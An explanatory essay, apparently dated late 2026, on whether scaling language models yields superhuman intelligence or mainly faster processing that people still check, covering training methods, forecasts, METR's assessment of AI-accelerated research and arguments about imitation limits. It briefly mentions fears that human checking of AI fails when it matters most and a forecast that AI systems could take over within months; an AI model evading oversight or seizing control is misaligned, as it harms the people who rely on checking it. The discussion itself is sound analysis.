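# Does scaling language models lead to superhuman intelligence, or to faster data processing that people must still check?

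## What the question asks

A language model is a computer program that predicts which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a passage. By repeating that step, it writes answers, essays and working software. Since about 2020, developers have improved these models largely by scaling, which means using more computing power, usually with more data and a larger network. Some forecasters expect scaling to continue until models reason better than any living person. Others expect the models' ability to level off, resulting in systems that process large amounts of information very quickly while people check the output.

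How capable language models become and how much people must check their work are separate questions, though the question sounds like a choice between two futures. The word "superhuman" is also ambiguous. Sorting this out takes some background on how the models work.

### What a language model learns

The program contains a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At the start of training the parameters are random, and so are the predictions. The training process shows the network a stretch of existing text, compares its guess about the next word with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters so that the right word would have scored a little higher. It repeats this an enormous number of times. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) gives the example of "the cat jumped on the", from which a reader can infer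 a good deal about what comes next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Engineers measure the remaining error, called the loss, on text kept out of training.

Some argue that because text records things that happen in the world, a network that is very good at guessing the next word, even in text it has never seen, must have captured something about how those things happen. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this the compression hypothesis. The evidence for it is mixed. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the AI news site Transformer, describes two experiments. In 2022 researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. A later group trained models on driving directions in New York City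 until their predictions were nearly flawless, but found an internal map full of impossible routes. A model can evidently predict well with either an accurate or an inaccurate picture of the world, and its prediction error doesn't show which it has.

### Three ways to spend computing power

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model does the word-guessing described above on as much text as the developer can gather. The loss falls along a curve so regular that engineers can test designs on small models and predict how a large one will perform. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, explained pretraining's appeal to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Developers use all the data, so they don't have to think hard about which to choose, and a company that buys more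 computers knows it will get some return. However, the supply of human-written text is limited.

Reinforcement learning with automatic checking comes afterwards. The developer gives the model a task with a clear right answer, such as a programming exercise. The model works through thousands of steps, sometimes hundreds of thousands, and produces a solution. A program marks the solution, and the training process makes the steps of a successful attempt more likely. In the method's simple form, the model learns nothing until the attempt is over, so it learns only a little from each long attempt, and training can use a great deal of computing power. Sutskever told Patel that, going by what people were posting on Twitter, companies already used more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Transformer credits the method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding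 and computer use. It depends on checkable tasks, whose results a person or program can judge right or wrong quickly, cheaply and accurately. Choosing a research direction is hard to check because no program can mark the choice, and judging it takes an expert or years of waiting.

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a finished model. The model can use it to write a longer chain of reasoning before answering, or to attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. A user can also run many agents at once, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. According to Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher cited in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times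 longer. Poker is one narrow game, so we shouldn't expect the same ratio for language models in general. A developer also pays for pretraining only once, while inference costs money every time someone asks a question.

The claim that scaling has or hasn't stopped working is ambiguous. Pretraining may be yielding less while reinforcement learning yields more. Even for pretraining alone, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two hypotheses. The weak scaling hypothesis holds that loss keeps falling as computing power grows, which a flat curve would refute. The strong one holds that new abilities appear as the loss falls. The strong hypothesis is the one people care about, but it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when, so Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no result could refute it. They ask its proponents to name the abilities in advance.

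### Faster, more, or better

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three possible forms of superhuman intellect. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) reproduces his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, illustrates the three forms with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

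Speed and numbers are not quite interchangeable. A collective needs a task that splits into parts, loses effort to communication between its members, and cannot finish any single part sooner. The guide gives the example of looking up a fact online, where a person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. Quality is different from both, and the guide explains it by the gap between people and other animals, since chimpanzees will not solve a page of algebra however many of them work on it or however long they take.

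"Faster data processing" corresponds to speed and collective superintelligence. "Superhuman intelligence" here means quality superintelligence, the ability to solve problems or make judgements that the best people cannot. *How to Measure the Intelligence of Large Language Models?* (2024) made a similar distinction between quantitative and qualitative intelligence, and predicted that models would hold a large part of human knowledge without quickly surpassing the quality of human output. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam applied the distinction to large groups of agents. On current data, such groups solve many problems sooner but add much less on harder ones.

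Superhuman intelligence is easier to distinguish from faster data processing in theory than in a real system. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a deliberately high bar for artificial superintelligence. On virtually every task, the system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on that single problem with the technology of 2010. A system could do this by working faster, running more copies or thinking better, and it would be hard to tell which from the results alone. Nobody can test whether enough capable people, given enough time, would have achieved the same results.

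Bostrom also thought that any of the three forms could, over time, develop the technology to create the others. If so, a system that is only faster would eventually lead to one that thinks better, and a limit on the quality of its thinking would only delay this. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) found this an odd conclusion to draw about intelligence that has only been sped up. His doubt seems a fair response to optimism about speed in general, because thinking faster helps only if that kind of thinking can produce the missing idea.

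### Two claims in one

The claim that people must keep checking models' output can be true without the claim that ability will plateau, and vice versa. A plateau is a lasting fall in the rate at which ability improves despite continued scaling. The two claims are usually made together, which is understandable because if models stop improving, their mistakes remain and someone has to catch them.

| | People must go on checking | People can stop checking |
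|---|---|---|
| Ability keeps rising | A model designs treatments that no medical team would have found; doctors still run the trials and decide which side effects are acceptable | A model proves theorems beyond any living mathematician; a proof checker confirms every step |
| Ability levels off | Models draft contracts in bulk at today's standard; lawyers read each one before it goes out | Models convert old software to a newer programming language at today's standard; automated tests catch the errors |

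A single model could fall into several of these categories, depending on the task. A program can check a proof, but finding out whether a treatment works requires testing it on patients, however capable the model is.

Nor would a plateau mean that little changes. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms would cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year, even if investment stopped growing. At that rate a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the result "cognitive industrialization", and it needs no further breakthrough at the frontier, only a continuation of present trends in cost. (They themselves think a plateau near human level unlikely, at least for AI systems working in groups.)

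Someone can expect AI capabilities to rise steeply and still think people must check the output. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes what he calls the "superintelligence perspective": within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. None of these claims implies that people can safely stop checking. Many who hold this view work on AI safety, where a common fear is that checking will fail when it matters most.

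### What checking is for

Before relying on a model's output, people check it for at least three reasons: to see whether it is correct, to see whether it is what they wanted, and to establish who is responsible for it.

Lean is a programming language with a checker that mechanically confirms each step of a proof. The checker determines whether the proof is correct, but somebody still has to read the formal statement to see whether it is the theorem the mathematician had in mind. Software tests have the same gap, since a program can pass all of them and be of no use to the customer. Genewein and colleagues make the general point that even if people could no longer contribute any thinking to a superintelligence, they would still be needed to get from it what people find useful and worthwhile.

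Being responsible for a result is different from checking that it is correct. When a structural engineer signs off a set of drawings, clients, courts and licensing bodies can hold the engineer to account if the building cracks. A more accurate model would make it safer to sign, but it would not replace the engineer as the person they can sue. Legislators could move the liability, for instance to the model's developer, but that would be a political decision, and better models would not bring it about by themselves. Someone can therefore consistently believe that machines will soon check correctness better than people do, and that people will go on signing for the results for decades.

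### How the debate got here

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin trace the optimism about scaling to two observations. The first is that general methods backed by increasing computing power kept beating methods that drew on human expertise in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, a pattern the AI researcher Rich Sutton called the bitter lesson in a 2019 essay. The second is that the basic methods for training neural networks already existed in the 1980s but became effective only in the 2010s, once researchers had bigger datasets and better hardware. Then in 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the loss of language models fell predictably with scale. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2. Sutskever later told Patel that companies loved the recipe because it was a low-risk way to invest, much easier than telling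 researchers to come up with something. By 2022 researchers were reporting abilities that seemed to appear abruptly in larger models, though Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed a year later that some of these jumps disappeared when the results were scored differently.

In November 2024, Hu and Tong reported delays and disappointing results at the major labs, and Sutskever told them that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "There is no wall," in a post quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on their continuing, though he wasn't certain. By then OpenAI had released o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in many steps before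 answering, and its rivals were building their own, so the computing power kept growing but went to reinforcement learning and inference. In 2025 Sutskever told Patel that the years from 2020 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", though a year earlier he had placed the age of scaling in the 2010s. He doubted that another hundredfold increase would transform everything. Stanford's five-yearly AI100 study, which Constantin (2026) covers in *Stanford AI100 report*, concluded in November 2026 that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that computing for frontier models costs too much, while Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working any time soon. They disagree less than it appears, because the Stanford panel expects the next phase to rely partly on giving models more time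 to reason, which also uses more computing power.

### What models can do in December 2026

Genewein and colleagues list some of the most advanced work AI systems have done, often at high cost. Systems translated Bun, a 500,000-line software project, into another programming language in under two weeks. They found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that give local users privileges they should not have. They also produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow. Transformer notes that models now carry out many long, complicated tasks without human oversight, though often not reliably. Their abilities are also uneven. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found systems that excel in complex settings but fail at counting objects. The unevenness persists in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest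 frontier model at the start of December. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged it intelligent but a step back on many forms of usefulness, and he continued to work mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

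## The case that scaling leads to general superhuman ability

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, defines two milestones for the ability it expects. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely only on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. This second milestone is superhuman in quality, but it is a lower bar than the one Genewein and colleagues set.

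Others reach similar conclusions. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) would arrive by 2030. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thinks a simple extrapolation of current trends leads to superintelligence within a year. Some leaders of the large labs also think the change is close. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that he saw a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that build better ones in turn, by the end of 2028, according to the investor news service Futunn.

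Todd's case rests on pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute and agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task. When people in this camp say that scaling works, they mean that these four together keep producing better models.

### Predicted limits that models have passed

Todd's March 2025 article predicted that all four drivers would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. It had been reasonable to expect slower progress in late 2024, when several labs reported disappointing returns from larger pretraining runs. Todd (2026) reviewed his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most had been too low.

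Todd underestimated progress by a wide margin on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In August 2025 he expected the best model to solve 32% of the problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average expert forecast, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. AI researchers did worse on open mathematical problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median guess was that AI would not solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given something like that a 7% chance by the end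 of 2027.

Cotra made the same mistake about software. In January 2026 she forecast the best time horizon any model would have at the end of the year. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which it succeeds half the time. The leading model's time horizon was then about five hours, and her median forecast was 24 hours. She reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that a model released in February had already reached about 12. The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. But the model solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. By March she was guessing that the best time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

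According to Todd, informed people kept guessing low because progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he and others split the difference between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the early part of the curve. On the scale where progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, so models can seem to have made almost no progress on a benchmark shortly before they master it.

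The most aggressive forecasts were too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd found that lab leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. So the underestimates were mostly of models' test performance and the labs' revenue. If people have wrongly predicted several times that scaling was about to hit a limit, we should trust the next such prediction less, but scaling could still hit a real limit later.

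### One recipe for many skills

For most of the history of AI, developers had to build a separate program for each skill, such as chess or translation. Language models are pretrained on text of every kind, and better training tends to improve their law, chemistry and programming together. Developers don't need a theory of each skill to produce it. People who expect general superhuman ability see this as a reason to think that more of the same training will produce skills today's models still lack, such as good judgement about which research to pursue.

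The results Todd collected fit this, since the same few families of models beat expectations in mathematics, programming contests and long software jobs. Anthropic has also reported gains on work with less precise instructions. Its June 2026 figures, reported by Tom's Hardware, show Claude succeeding at 76% of its hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. In another internal test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

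Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and software, though, where developers can train a model directly on automatically checked answers. It is good evidence that one training method works for many checkable skills, but weaker evidence that the same method will work for skills that nobody has a program to check.

### Human level as a point on the way

Human ability ranges from the beginner to the best expert alive, and proponents know of no mechanism that would stop a model's improvement at the top of that range. Pretraining alone teaches a model to imitate text written by people, so a perfect imitator would write like them. Reinforcement learning with automatic checking rewards any solution that passes the check, even one no person has thought of. This seems to have mattered a great deal in mathematics. Todd says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with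 known answers and having new insights, and he now thinks models are arguably beyond human level in mathematics.

Cotra gives a reason to doubt that long projects will be another limit on what AI agents can do. Fixing one bug is hard to divide between people, because each step depends on everything before it. A month of work divides fairly well, and years of work nearly always consist of smaller projects. If that is right, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some planning and handing out the work and others doing it. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that each worker can ignore the rest might itself be a two-month task.

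The AI Futures Project makes the same assumption in its forecasts. One of its methods projects that research taste, the ability to choose informative experiments, will keep improving at its recent rate past the level of human researchers. For that to happen, the model needs a source of feedback that still works once it is better than the people it learned from. A proof checker can provide this in mathematics, but feedback on research taste comes from the results of experiments, which take computing power and time.

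### AI that speeds up AI research

The argument that has changed the most minds in 2026 concerns those experiments. AI researchers look for better algorithms and training methods, which give more ability for the same computing power. If models take over part of that work, improvements arrive sooner, and the improved models can take over more of it. The economist Noah Smith quotes a post about OpenAI's priorities in his introduction to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). According to the post, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that models that can do AI research are the company's top aim by a wide margin, ahead of models that sell.

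For most of the year, the evidence came from the labs themselves and was hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because the figure counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that if the new code was as good as the old, standard economic models still imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. METR (2026) also objected to a staff survey Anthropic used to judge how much its models helped, criticizing the small sample and the framing of the questions and citing its own earlier research on how inaccurately people answer such surveys.

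Anthropic has also shared a graph tracking the percentage of its research and development tasks at various levels of automation over time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Todd's extrapolation of these data, in which Claude leads internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it by the end of that year. Claude may well have taken over the easiest tasks first, in which case automating the rest would be slower.

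### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment beyond free use of the models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

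METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Unreleased models contribute to this result. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old pace, but that the unreleased models make this interpretation hard to defend.

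The size of the speed-up depends a lot on the analysis. With other reasonable choices, METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and when it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

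METR's rough guess is that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Scaling produced models good enough to help with research, but on METR's account the recent acceleration came from better methods rather than from adding computing power more quickly. AI progress could therefore keep accelerating even if raw scaling gives diminishing returns.

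This evidence has serious limits. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks and its reasons for crediting AI with so much of the speed-up. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) finds it unclear how well the result applies to more complex work, because much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Models are also nearing the top scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, a weakness METR acknowledges, according to Bot Mutiny. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers told it of "signs of life".

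### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger speed-up of the researchers. She did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version.

Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. Suppose for simplicity that each used to contribute one unit a year. If computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three to double the total from two units to four. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of two to three times the old rate.

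Better methods depend on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, using a standard economic formula in which output grows with the square root of each. If computing power for experiments hasn't grown any faster than before, a two- to threefold improvement requires four to nine times as much researchers' work. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Taking this into account, she estimates about ten times, with a wide margin either way.

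A tenfold speed-up of this kind is much more than having ten assistants. It would be as if each researcher could think, read and type ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate.

The same arithmetic can also support the opposite conclusion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written some months earlier, called even a fourfold speed-up of this kind very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI research to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster this year. If a tenfold speed-up still seems implausible for systems that cannot do the most important work alone, either METR's estimate is too high or Cotra's formula is wrong, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell which.

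### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but he doubts that this will lead to runaway improvement. He calculated from the best data available in September 2026 that the feedback loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

A simplified example, not Naam's own model, illustrates this. Suppose researchers make an improvement of size 1. The improved AI helps them find a further improvement of size r, which leads to another of size r × r, and so on. If r is below 1, the total improvement is 1/(1 − r).

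| r, the further gain from each gain | Total from an initial gain of 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | Grows without limit |

If the feedback loop has to be five to ten times stronger for r to reach 1, then r is now between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, the feedback adds a quarter to what people achieve and then dies out. At 1, each round adds as much as the last, and above 1 each round adds more, which is the runaway case.

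Naam expects a weak loop mainly because ideas get harder to find. He argues that keeping up a steady pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed merely to stop progress from slowing. He also thinks benchmarks make AI research look easier to automate than it is. Another of his points was that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, but METR's assessment, published about six weeks after his essay, weakens it. In the same illustration, an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times would put r at about 0.4, so the loop would need to be about two and a half times stronger. The 1.4 figure for all developers would put r at no more than 0.3, even if AI had caused the whole speed-up. These estimates are too crude to replace Naam's calculation, but they show how much the answer depends on the starting measurement.

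They also leave r fixed, and Cotra and Naam disagree mostly about how r will change. Both accept that each discovery makes the next one harder. Cotra thinks AI's contribution could grow fast enough to more than offset this, because every improvement makes the models better researchers. Naam thinks current data are evidence against this, though he grants that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the coming year. This finding somewhat supports Cotra's view, but the evidence for it is not public.

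### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report led forecasters to expect faster progress. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the AI Futures Project's authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

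The change was abrupt. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts were only slightly shorter than before. They calculate that METR's findings imply a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, which is about the result of attributing 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 to AI. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

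They checked the new forecast with several methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on the automation of its own research gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's current estimate, the median is February 2027, or later if the runs must also match the slower pace of May. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they didn't share much of their data. Nearly all of it comes from METR's assessment or Anthropic's reports about itself, and an error there would shift several of the dates together.

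Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for Defense One that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also notes that many people remain sceptical.

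Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in late November, is among the more cautious. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that this gap is not huge and that even Erdil's estimate is high enough to need a plan.

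## The case that scaling brings speed and volume, not deeper intelligence

People who forecast superhuman AI within a few years assume that the training that made models good at mathematics and software will also give them the skills they still lack. Some prominent researchers doubt this. The strongest version of their argument is that a language model learns from a record of what people have already thought. More computing power lets developers train models on more of that record, get answers faster and run more copies at once. On this view, none of these gains adds a kind of thinking that the record lacks, so they don't make the models' intelligence deeper.

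According to Transformer, Yann LeCun said while he was still Meta's chief AI scientist that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). He and Sutskever both expect machines to surpass people eventually, but they doubt that larger versions of today's language models will do it.

### Outplaying the teacher

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a person wrote. A chess student who aimed only to predict an average player's next move, and did so perfectly, would play like an average player. On this argument, imitation brings a model up to human level but no further.

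Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested the argument in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained a small language model on online chess games between fairly weak amateurs, rated no higher than 1,000. The model then played at a rating of about 1,500, but only when the researchers had it nearly always play the move to which it assigned the highest probability. When it chose moves at random in proportion to their probability, as a faithful imitator would, the advantage disappeared.

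This happens because weak players make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% split evenly among six blunders, so that each blunder gets 10% of the choices. A model that copies these frequencies finds the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always picks the most common move finds it every time. Over a whole game, the second model beats every player it learned from, because each of them blunders now and then.

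Averaging can't correct a mistake that most people make. If 60% of players make the same mistake in a position, the model makes it every time. Averaging also discards the brilliant move that one player in twenty finds, and it can't discover a move that nobody plays. Averaging the views of physicists in 1880 would have removed their calculation errors but not their belief in the ether. When Zhang and colleagues raised the limit on the players' ratings to 1,500, the model no longer outplayed the players, and the researchers attributed this to a lack of variety in the games.

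Trial and error can go further. In "AI scaling myths", a 2024 post on their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe how the game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero improved without any human games. Each program does a lot of calculation to choose a move, so it plays somewhat better than its neural network could alone. It then trains the network on those games, and the network learns to find such moves at once. With the improved network, the same calculation produces even better games, and the cycle repeats. The rules determine who won, so the program doesn't need a stronger player to learn from.

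Developers now use reinforcement learning with automatic checking to let language models try things and find out whether they worked. The imitation argument is therefore weak wherever this kind of feedback is available, though it is still a good argument against pretraining alone.

### Learning from too much

People learn from far less experience than models do. Transformer's writer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a Florida driving licence. Waymo's self-driving software has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the writer drove about 1,500 miles, so Waymo's real-world total is more than 130,000 times as large.

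The comparison somewhat overstates the human advantage. A teenager starts driving lessons with sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving, plus whatever evolution built in, and a company needs its cars to do much better than pass a driving test. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, suggested to Transformer that people may not be better at learning in general, only at learning what matters in the human world. People have no innate sense of how proteins fold, for example.

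Sutskever thinks the gap reflects a more basic problem, that models generalise much worse than people. In his interview with Patel, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career, and thinks today's models are like the first, but even more so. This would explain why a model can excel on tests but make elementary mistakes in practical use.

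Needing more experience makes training expensive, but it doesn't by itself limit how good a model can become. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, and a developer who has paid to train a skill once can copy it without limit. The argument that slow learning limits ability is much stronger where experience is scarce. Nobody can found a million companies or run a million ten-year drug programmes to generate training data, so a model that learns slowly from each example will have trouble with such work.

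A related complaint is that a model's weights (its parameters) stay fixed after training. A model that has difficulty with an unfamiliar job on Monday still has the same weights on Tuesday. It can use what it reads during a session, and software can supply Monday's notes, but notes are a poor substitute for practice. Developers can also train the next model on records of such work, which reduces the problem to a delay. Sutskever would prefer a system that learns on the job as a new employee does, and told Patel he expected one in roughly five to 20 years.

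LeCun wants to replace the language model's basic task. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel, so it can ignore irrelevant detail. Transformer reports that a robot running one version moved objects it had never seen before. The result is promising for short, specific tasks, but it does not come close to showing that the design can overtake language models. LeCun could still be right about what language models lack even if his replacement fails.

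### Good directions from a bad map

A model that has only learned which words tend to follow which may fail as soon as circumstances change, whereas one that has learned how the world the words describe works should cope. The Othello and New York experiments mentioned earlier seem to give conflicting evidence about which of these a model learns.

Kenneth Li and colleagues, who ran the Othello study, found a representation of the board in the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the model began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was evidently using the representation to make its predictions.

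In their 2024 New York study, Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that the models' faulty map did little harm until the models had to take detours. With 1% of streets closed, accuracy fell to about two-thirds. They also found that a model trained on random legal Othello games recovered the rules much better than one trained on games between strong players. Random games cover far more of what the rules allow, since strong players keep to a small part of it.

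This partly reconciles the two results. A model can form an accurate picture of a small world if its training covers that world thoroughly, but with patchier coverage the picture can be wrong without anyone noticing. Scaling should therefore help much more when it adds varied training data than when it adds more of the same. Both experiments used small models trained on a single task, so it is hard to say how far the results apply to frontier models.

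The detours also show why people would have to keep checking the output of a model with a faulty inner picture. A driver who had followed the model's directions for a month would have good reason to trust them, but couldn't tell which street closure would make them useless.

Models built to simulate the world haven't solved the problem either. World Labs, a company that makes one, wrote that its own system and Google's Genie 3 show "what a viewer would see, not what is".

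### A net with holes

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Unreasonable Labs, told the publication Transformer that language models are like "a very, very dense net". In his account, more data and parameters make the mesh finer, but some small holes always remain. The human mind keeps revising its own web of concepts, he argues, which is how people came up with numbers and entropy. A trained language model can recombine the concepts it has stored but can't add new ones, because its structure and weights no longer change. He wants to combine language models with a symbolic system, which manipulates explicit concepts by rules.

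Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument about skills. If a model can do little beyond the tasks represented in its training data, more data stops helping once there are no new tasks left to add.

Cao's own example gives him little support. Unreasonable Labs said that an engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and that the system proposed a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and it produced something similar that looked passable to them, though they are not engineers. Scientists had published papers on such lattices for decades, so neither system had to invent the idea.

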